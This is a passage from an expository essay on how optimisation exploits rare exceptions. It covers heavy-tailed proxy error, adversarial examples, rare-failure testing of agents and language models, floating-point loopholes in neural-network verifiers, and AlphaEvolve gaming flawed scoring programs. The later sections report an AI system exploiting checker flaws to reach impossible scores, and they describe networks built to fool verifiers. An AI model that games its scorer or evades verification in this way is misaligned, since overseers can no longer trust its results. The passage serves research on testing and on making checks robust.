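If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which option is chosen. Suppose μ is 0 and s² is 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.6. Another with an estimate of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 1, so it is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

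Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average. The posterior mean is the expected true value given all the estimates, and the estimates already determine which option wins, so knowing that it won adds no information. This guarantee assumes that the prior and the error distribution are correct, and it holds only on average over the prior, so it may fail badly in a particular problem. If the error model omits a rare but enormous error, shrinking the estimates may not help much. For example, when k is one half, a faulty estimate of 50 shrinks to 25 and still beats any ordinary option.

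### The tail of the error

Whether an enormous score indicates enormous value or an enormous error depends on the *tails* of their distributions, meaning how quickly larger and larger values become improbable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with the model

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal, M is the measure that people optimise, and ξ is a discrepancy independent of G. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang select the fraction α of options with the highest M, and examine how G and M are related among them as α shrinks.

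In the normal case, G has variance 1 and ξ has variance ε². Options with measure m have an average goal of m/(1 + ε²), so a higher threshold always improves the goal on average. The correlation between G and M among the selected options falls to zero, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that the measure remains useful as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). If the correlation over all options is 0.99, this bound is about 2 in 100 billion.

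A *power-law* discrepancy has a much heavier tail. Suppose G is uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability that ξ exceeds x is (0.01/x)³ for x above 0.01. The correlation between G and M is then above 0.999. For a threshold m of at least 1.01, an option with goal g passes with probability (0.01/(m − g))³. Weighting g by these probabilities gives an average goal of m/(2m − 1) among the options that pass.

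| Options kept | Threshold for M | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.5 |
| Top 10% | 0.915 | 0.95 |
| Top 0.5% | 1.01 | 0.990 |
| Top 1 in 20,000 | 1.1 | 0.917 |
| Top 1 in 2.7 million | 2 | 0.667 |
| Top 1 in 850 million | 10 | 0.526 |

Selection raises the average goal at first, but extreme selection loses almost all of that gain. To reach a threshold of 10, the best possible option needs a discrepancy of 9 and the worst needs one of 10. Under this power law, the larger discrepancy is only 27% less likely, so passing the threshold is only weak evidence of a high goal value. If the discrepancy were normal with the same variance, the larger one would be astronomically less likely, and the average goal would approach 1. For an exponential discrepancy, which lies between these two cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average goal stops changing once the threshold is high enough.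 With the same variance as here, it would settle at about 0.991. All three cases have the same correlation over the whole population, so a designer cannot use that correlation to determine which one applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that with a power-law discrepancy and a uniform goal, G and M become negatively correlated among the top scorers. An option with a low G needs a larger discrepancy to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the more the actual discrepancy exceeds it on average.

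If the goal has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on how the two tails compare. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, because extreme scores mostly come from extreme goals. When the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the correlation becomes negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem has the switch occurring where the two exponents are equal, but the constant in their formula has the sign they claim only if the exponents differ by more than 1. If the discrepancy's tail is only slightly heavier, stronger selection still improves the goal on average.

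When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the average goal in the table never falls below 0.5, its value without selection. When the discrepancy depends on the goal, the average can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse.

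El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose measure underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's preferences. The measure and the goal correlated at 0.8 over 100,000 random settings of the algorithm. The setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

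One possible defence is to combine several measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if the measures have independent discrepancies, their average has a discrepancy as heavy-tailed as the worst of them, and suggest using robust statistics instead. The median of three independent discrepancies, for example, can exceed a level only if at least two of them do, so if each has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, the median's chance is about three in a trillion.

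*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses theorems of this kind to argue more broadly that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, so they need a principled limit on it. The tail results support the claim that developers cannot know this in advance, since ordinary samples contain few extreme errors. But they do not establish that every system has such a point, because in the normal case more selection keeps helping.

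### Fast on random keys, slow on chosen ones

Programmers often judge an algorithm by its average running time on random inputs. But an attacker who wants to slow a program down can act as an optimiser and search for the inputs that make it run longest.

A *hash table*, a common way to store and look up data, uses a *hash function* to assign each key, such as a name, to one of n slots. Keys that share a slot form a list, which the program searches one key at a time. If n random keys go into n slots, each pair of keys shares a slot with probability 1/n, so on average (n − 1)/2 pairs share a slot, or about 5,000 pairs for 10,000 keys. If all 10,000 keys share one slot, there are about 50 million such pairs, and inserting the keys takes roughly that many comparisons.

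The probability that 10,000 random keys all land in the same slot of a 10,000-slot hash table is 10⁻³⁹⁹⁹⁶, so random testing will never produce such a set of keys. But such sets must exist whenever there are far more possible keys than slots, and anyone who knows the hash function can look for them.

Crosby and Wallach (2003) demonstrated the problem in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* by slowing down hash tables in the programming language Perl, the web proxy Squid and the network monitor Bro. After six minutes of chosen traffic, at a lower data rate than a typical dial-up modem's, a dedicated Bro server was using all its processing power and dropping up to 71% of its traffic.

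Their repair was *universal hashing*, in which the program draws its hash function h at random from a special family and keeps it secret. For any two different keys, a randomly drawn function from this family puts them in the same slot with probability at most 1/n. Write C(S, h) for the number of colliding pairs when the n keys in S go through the function h. Adding up the probabilities for all pairs gives

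E[C(S, h)] ≤ (n − 1)/2 for every set S,

where the average is over the random choice of h. An ordinary hash table has a low average only over random keys. With universal hashing, the average is low for every set of keys, including the worst one. Crosby and Wallach found that this could perform about as well as commonly used hash functions.

Secrecy is essential because the bound assumes that S does not depend on h. The bound applies to any keys the attacker chooses without information about h. But an attacker who sees h first can pick the S that makes C(S, h) largest, which may be all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. As with the earlier proxy that spikes at a random point U, an optimiser can reliably hit the exception only if it knows the random draw when it chooses.

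Even if h is secret at first, an attacker who can measure the program's response times may learn which keys collide and use this to choose later keys. Those keys then depend on h, so the bound for universal hashing no longer applies to them.

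## How directed search finds failures that random testing misses

An attacker who knows a hash function can find sets of keys that random testing would never produce. A tester who sees no failures in n independent random tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on random inputs is below about 3/n. If a system fails with probability p on each random input, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that for small p this is about e^(−c) when n = c/p. For c = 3 it is about 0.05, so if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, all n tests would pass at most about 5% of the time.

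By this rule, 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, and 20 million with a rate as high as 1.5 in ten million. Uesato and colleagues imagine a maker of self-driving cars for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles, so the cars are worth deploying only if they crash less than once per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash. After 100 million, the confidence would be only 63%.

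The rule applies only to inputs drawn from the reference distribution. Even after 20 million tests without a failure, an optimiser that keeps the best of ten million draws could still choose an exception up to 78% of the time.

### Following a slope

If each random trial has probability p of finding a failure, random search needs 1/p trials on average to find the first one, because it doesn't use near misses to choose later trials. A directed search does, using a score that rises as trials get closer to failure.

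A system whose inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions might fail only where the first coordinate exceeds 0.2325. At a random point, each coordinate is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. The threshold is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure rate is about one in ten million, and random search needs about ten million trials on average. A search that can measure the first coordinate can increase it at each step. From a typical starting point, where the coordinate is near 0, it reaches a failure in about 24 steps of length 0.01.

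If a directed search received only a pass or fail result for each trial, it would have no basis for choosing a direction that leads closer to failure, so it would do no better than random testing.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a neural network trained to tell apart two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 50 million random points. It then correctly classified all 20 million new random points it was given, 10 million from each sphere.

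Next they searched for errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly moving it in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. After each step they rescaled the point to put it back on its original sphere, so the correct answer never changed and random sampling could have produced every point they visited.

The search found errors close to ordinary points. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error the search found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

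Gilmer and colleagues also drew flat slices through the 500-dimensional space. The two spheres appear as circles in these slices. In a slice along random directions, the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the circles. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the whole outer circle.

The paper puts the error rate below 1 in 10 million, a slightly stronger claim than the test supports. At that rate, 20 million samples would produce no errors 13.5% of the time. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 in 10 million for both spheres together, or 3 in 10 million for the inner sphere alone.

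### Concentration of measure

Errors can be rare and still lie close to typical inputs because of *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains half of it. On a sphere of radius 1, the share of the surface that lies inside a given hemisphere or within 0.1 of it rises from 55% in three dimensions to about 99% in 500.

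A smaller set is also close to most points, though not quite as close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. They only sketch the proof, which uses a normal approximation. Of all error sets with the same probability, the one that stays furthest from random points is a cap, like the region above 0.2325 in the earlier example. Random points have a first coordinate close to 0, so their distance to the cap is roughly the height at which the cap begins.

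For an error rate of μ = 10⁻⁷ and n = 500, the bound on the distance is 5.2/22.4, or about 0.23. With an error rate of 1%, it is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, to about 1.6 in a million. The distance therefore grows slowly as errors become rarer.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on different amounts of data. When errors were common enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound. In the network that made no errors on 20 million samples, errors were closer than the geometry required. A cap of errors at the same average distance, 0.18, would produce an error rate of about 3 in 100,000, roughly a hundred times the highest rate consistent with that test.

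### When the errors disappear

The same paper has evidence that such errors can be avoided. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors from 100 starting points, although it could have missed some. They also tried a simpler "quadratic" network, whose errors can be calculated from a formula without a search.

This network squares a point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds 1, it assigns the point to the outer sphere. It makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range, so the network made no errors.

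With only a million training points, the network again classified 20 million random points correctly, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper is inconsistent about the number of wrong coefficients and the estimated error rate, which are 325 and 10⁻²⁰ in the text but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption.

A made-up example shows how so many wrong coefficients can go unnoticed. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all the axes, so its sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8. That is below 1, so the network classifies the point correctly. The chance of an error is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴. But a search can find a point that lies exactly on one of the axes with coefficient 1.1, where the sum is 1.1 and the network is wrong.

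In this case, the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use would greatly overestimate the error rate, putting it at about 10⁻¹⁸. Both of their published estimates may be similarly unreliable.

Training can also create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in range and trained it further. Its average loss on new points kept falling, but after 1,000 training steps a search could find errors again. Training minimised average loss, which can fall even as the network becomes wrong on points that almost never occur.

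### Does geometry explain errors on real images?

The bound applies to points spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs are not. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from a random image. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away as the network's were.

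*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) examines a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem implies that nearly every image has an adversarial example close by if the images of each class are spread widely enough across the space of possible images. To check this condition, the paper puts a box around each class and measures how the box's volume shrinks with the number of dimensions n. It writes the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more compact class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With values like these, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a nearby adversarial example is negative, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

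The measurement is rough. The box needs more images than dimensions, so they turned a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them. This may make the classes look more compact than they are.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of images, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and measured how much they had to alter the images to fool each network 90% of the time. The required change per pixel fell as resolution rose, which made adversarial examples easier to construct. This was also true of networks with defences such as adversarial training, which adds the failures that a search finds to the training data.

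"Easier" here means a smaller mean squared change per pixel. An image at 400 × 400 has 39 times as many pixels as one at 64 × 64, so the mean squared change could fall tenfold while the total distance, which Gilmer and colleagues measure, doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. Concentration of measure explains why rare errors *can* be close to everything, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause in real image classifiers.

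### Searching for failures before deployment

Testers can use directed search themselves. Uesato and colleagues used it to look for failures in two simulated agents, one that drives a racing car and one that keeps a humanoid body standing. The agents failed if the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

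A fall either happens or doesn't, so the outcome alone doesn't show which starting conditions are closer to causing one. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial pose. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training, when it was weaker. The search draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails.

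| Agent | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, directed search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each figure is the median over five agents, so the columns do not divide exactly. The saving in time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

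This search is best-of-n with the predicted probability of failure as the score, so it uses the same selection pressure that makes an optimiser dangerous to find failures efficiently. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid. Since best-of-n makes no starting condition more than n times more likely, the search could reduce the number of episodes needed by at most a factor of n. Raising n tenfold reduced the number needed by a further factor of 1.7 for driving and 2.4 for the humanoid.

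### From finding failures to counting them

Finding a failure proves that the exception set is not empty, but it does not show how likely the exceptions are. *Importance sampling* recovers the probability from a biased search. If the search makes a starting condition w times likelier than it is under the reference distribution, each failure from that start counts as 1/w of a failure. In the earlier notation,

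R(E) = ∫_E (1/w(x)) dQ(x),

which reverses the formula for Q(E). The average of the weighted failures is correct in expectation, provided the search can reach every start from which the agent might fail.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. Importance sampling picked a version that fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

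The method can miss rare exceptions if the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous starts as safe. The search will then seldom try those starts, and the estimate will usually be too low. Such misratings could occur if the finished agent fails in ways that its weaker versions did not. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

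### Very small probabilities in language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the same problem for language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a small model would choose a particular token next when given a random string. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed the estimation methods only about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

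Two of the methods use importance sampling, following gradients towards inputs that produce the target token. Another instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

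However, Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling fails if the search cannot find an example. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be infeasible to reverse. No known search could find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate. The codes behave like random numbers, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A person who chose an input and published only its code would know of an exception that nobody else could find.

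In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a less extreme version of this on the same test. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and so returned an estimate of zero, although the true probability was positive. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

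Parulekar and Liu instead propose *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method keeps the samples that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats this until some produce it. It works on the model's internal activations and assumes a particular distribution for them.

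Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, which tended to be too high, but they varied more from token to token. The better method therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The true values are also uncertain, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Some activations their method reaches may not correspond to any real input. Both papers also use models with only one to four layers and count single tokens, whereas the failures that worry developers usually involve longer outputs.

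Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use full replies from larger models to estimate how often a fixed request gets a harmful reply. Testing one reply per request is inadequate, because many models that refuse a harmful request once will comply at least once in 10,000 attempts. To sample harmful replies more often, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make it less safe, then reweight the replies to match the original model's probabilities.

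This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, only about 5% of batches that size would contain a harmful reply. The reweighting is valid only if the altered model can produce every reply that the original can, meaning that the original distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the altered one. Angell and colleagues can ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's.

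### When a search finds nothing

If a test on n random inputs finds no failures, it limits the failure rate to about 3/n. A gradient search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because it may have stopped on a local peak, or the score may not have risen near the failures. It shows only that this search, with these starting points and this many steps, did not reach one. For the quadratic network, however, checking that all 500 coefficients are in range proves that there are no errors.

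A tester can combine the two methods by making half of n tests random and half directed. If none fails, the random half still puts an upper bound of about 6/n on the failure rate under the reference distribution. The directed half has a chance of finding failures far rarer than that.

Testers can also sample from the optimiser itself if it involves randomness, as best-of-n does. They run it k times independently and check the true value of each option it picks. If none is an exception, the 3/n rule bounds the optimiser's chance of picking one at about 3/k, however common exceptions are under the reference distribution. Testers have to start again if the optimiser gets a larger n, a new proxy or a stronger search, because each of these changes the distribution of its choices.

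Neither random testing nor importance sampling helps with null exceptions, since the correct estimate of their probability is zero. But an exact maximiser selects a single option, so checking that option's true value before using it exposes the error, whether the option is the earlier trap at x = 1 or the spike at x = 0.2.

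## Exceptions created by rounding and tolerances

Checking the option that an optimiser picks exposes an error only if the check is correct. Most checks run on computers, which round numbers and often treat close numbers as equal. A theorem about real numbers can therefore fail in a program that seems to implement it, and an optimiser may find the inputs where it fails.

### Rounding, underflow and tolerances

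The common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign, a 23-bit fraction and an 8-bit exponent, much like scientific notation. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number that fits the format. The format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

*Underflow* happens when a result is so close to zero that the computer replaces it with 0. The smallest ordinary positive number in the 32-bit format is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller "denormal" numbers exist, but some software turns them into 0. The gap between 0 and 2⁻¹²⁶ is then 2²³ (8.4 million) times as wide as the gap between 2⁻¹²⁶ and the next number up. A draw from the standard normal distribution falls this close to zero with a probability of about one in 10³⁸, so random tests on numbers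 of ordinary size will almost certainly not reveal the problem.

Because rounding makes exact equality unreliable, many programs treat two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small *tolerance*, such as 10⁻⁸. If x and y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the pairs with x = y form a null set, but the pairs within 10⁻⁸ of each other have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a long random search can find one. A tolerance can also make a program accept a solution to a problem that has none. The equation x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 has no real solution, but x = 0 satisfies it to within 10⁻⁸.

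### A linear network that computes nonlinear functions

A linear layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Networks normally apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU between these layers, because otherwise the layers collapse into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is a single linear layer, so in theory a stack of linear layers can do no more than one layer can. The proof uses the rule that (a + b)c = ac + bc, which underflow can break. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an example. Write m for 2⁻¹²⁶, and let a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. Then

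- (a + b)c = 0 × c = 0, because 0.9m is smaller than m and becomes 0;
- ac + bc = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The example works only if addition turns numbers below m into 0 and multiplication does not. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, behaved roughly this way, since matrix multiplication kept such numbers and other operations turned them into 0.

To exploit this, OpenAI divided the output of the first layer by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the final output by 2¹²⁵. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but on the computer, any intermediate value that would have been between −0.5 and 0.5 without the division became 0, while larger values did not. This threshold gave the network a nonlinear function between its layers.

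Ordinary training could not make use of the threshold. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates gradients from the formula for each layer, and the formula for a linear layer does not include underflow, so the gradients are those of a truly linear network. *Evolution strategies* instead make random changes to the weights, run each altered network and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. The scores come from actual runs, so they reflect the computer's real arithmetic, including underflow.

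Trained with backpropagation, the linear network reached 94% accuracy on the MNIST training digits and 92% on test images. With evolution strategies and the rescaling, these figures rose to over 99% and 96.7%. OpenAI had deliberately scaled the network into the underflow range, so the optimiser did not find it by itself. The exception did no harm here, because the designers wanted accuracy on new images. It would matter to someone who chose a linear network because linear functions are easy to analyse, and then relied on that analysis.

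### Misclassified images inside a certified region

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network, for example that it gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A *complete* verifier should always either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to properties that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified. MIPVerify treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the network and the verifier both compute with rounded numbers.

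The *margin* of an image is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The answer stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so the verifier has to show that the smallest margin in the region is above zero. A rounding error of one millionth makes no difference if the smallest margin is 0.5, but it can change the answer if the smallest margin is one ten-millionth.

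Jia and Rinard therefore looked for images at the edge of what the verifier would certify. They prove that such images exist whenever a network's scores are continuous and it classifies some image robustly but doesn't put every image in the same class. Along a path from an image with a positive smallest margin to one with a negative smallest margin, that margin takes every value in between, including values just above zero. To find one, they darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then made small random changes to the weakest point in the surrounding region, staying within that region, until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

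They tested a small network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained separately on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the convolutions, some on ordinary processors and some on graphics cards. They found a counterexample in 82 of the resulting 320 cases.

| Images | Cases | Counterexamples found |
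|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 160 | 16 |
| CIFAR10 | 160 | 66 |

Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes although it made up only a fifth of the cases. Many failed attempts never got close enough to the edge, partly because the verifier ran out of time. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. These figures are not an estimate of how often certified images fail in general, because Jia and Rinard chose the images to be as vulnerable as possible.

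*Incomplete* verifiers use looser bounds and sometimes fail to prove a true property. One of them, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones at the edge, so its looser bounds happened to absorb the rounding errors. This protection is not reliable, because Jia and Rinard made CROWN certify a false property too when they could design the network as well as the input.

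### Making the proof match the program

An obvious repair is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a region of radius 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has proved a limit on the verifier's own error, so no particular safety margin is known to be large enough. They discuss three alternatives:

- **Exact arithmetic** represents numbers as fractions and never rounds. It is likely to be slow, and the proof covers only a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which they knew of no deep-learning library to offer.
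- **Conservative arithmetic** keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With three decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the true answer. This is also known as *interval arithmetic*. The bounds have to cover the rounding errors of the deployed program, so a different method of convolution may need a new analysis.
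- **Quantised networks** restrict weights and intermediate values to evenly spaced numbers. If both are multiples of 0.1, every sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. If the rounding error is never more than 0.004, a computed result of 3.2735 can only stand for 3.27, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error completely. In general, the spacing of the results must be more than twice the largest possible error.

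Many verifiers now allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these verifiers bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, whereas users need a bound on what the deployed program returns. Suppose a network has to add 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit floating point. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers first obtains an interval containing only 1, the correct sum. A deployed program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first can return 0, which lies outside the interval. On parallel hardware, the order of addition may change from one run to the next.

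Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by constructing networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The result shows that a proof about the real-valued network cannot rule out deliberate tampering, though not that ordinary networks often behave this way, since these were built to deceive. Like Jia and Rinard, they see promise in a more restricted number format, in their case fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Some newer work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), aims to certify the rounded computation itself.

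### An impossible score in a search for graphs

People carried out those attacks deliberately, but a search for high scores can exploit similar arithmetic errors without anybody intending it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and modify programs, scores their output and builds on the best programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

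Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined. A triangle is three points that are all joined to each other. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of three-point sets that are triangles, given the share of all pairs that are joined. Mathematicians already know the answer for large graphs at every share of joined pairs, so Georgiev and colleagues could use the problem as a test.

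AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better. AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the one under the true minimum curve, which is impossible for a valid solution.

The graphs were genuine, but the lines between them were not. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. The known formula shows this for shares of edges between 1/2 and 2/3:

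| Share of pairs joined | Smallest possible share of triangles | Height of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/12 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

No large graph can reach the middle point of that line. Over the whole stretch, the area under the line is about 5% smaller than the area under the curve. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. It did this even though the instructions asked only for 100 lists of numbers and didn't say what the problem was.

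The fix replaced the straight lines with a bound that is always valid. Removing edges never creates triangles, so any smaller share of edges can be reached with the same share of triangles or a lower one. In a graph with n points, each added edge completes at most n − 2 triangles, so the share of triangles rises by at most about three times the increase in the share of edges. The new scoring program drew a horizontal line to the left from each plotted point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines.

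This area can never be smaller than the true one. With only the two graphs at 1/2 and 2/3, the new bound at 7/12 is 0.222, far above the true minimum of 0.119, but adding more graphs lowers it. Under the new score, the search converged on the correct curve. Georgiev and colleagues could recognise the original error because the score beat a proven optimum, but on an unsolved problem the same score could have looked like a discovery.

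### Other ways to satisfy a lenient checker

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the score depended on integrals of that function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. A numerical integration program evaluates a function at finitely many points. Like the earlier spike at x = 0.2, the values at those points do not affect the true integral, but they may be the only values the program uses. For instance, a function that equals 50 at the sampled points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of 0, but a program that averages the samples on the interval from 0 to 1 would report 50. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, which a program can integrate by adding up rectangles.

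A checker that allows for rounding errors can accept *degenerate* constructions, in which points almost coincide or lines are almost parallel. One problem asked for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. If four corners lie within a billionth of each other, their distances from a faraway corner are almost equal, so a checker with a fixed tolerance would accept them. To prevent this, the scoring program divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking that side then made the score worse unless the error shrank even faster. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, the checker required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, to stop AlphaEvolve from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.

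Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues compared two checkers for a family of problems about functions and their Fourier transforms: a fast one that used rounded numbers and could accept false solutions, and a slower one that used fractions. In a related problem on packing spheres, they had to use fractions and extended precision. Exactness can also narrow the search. To decide whether a point lies exactly on a line, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which excludes some valid arrangements.

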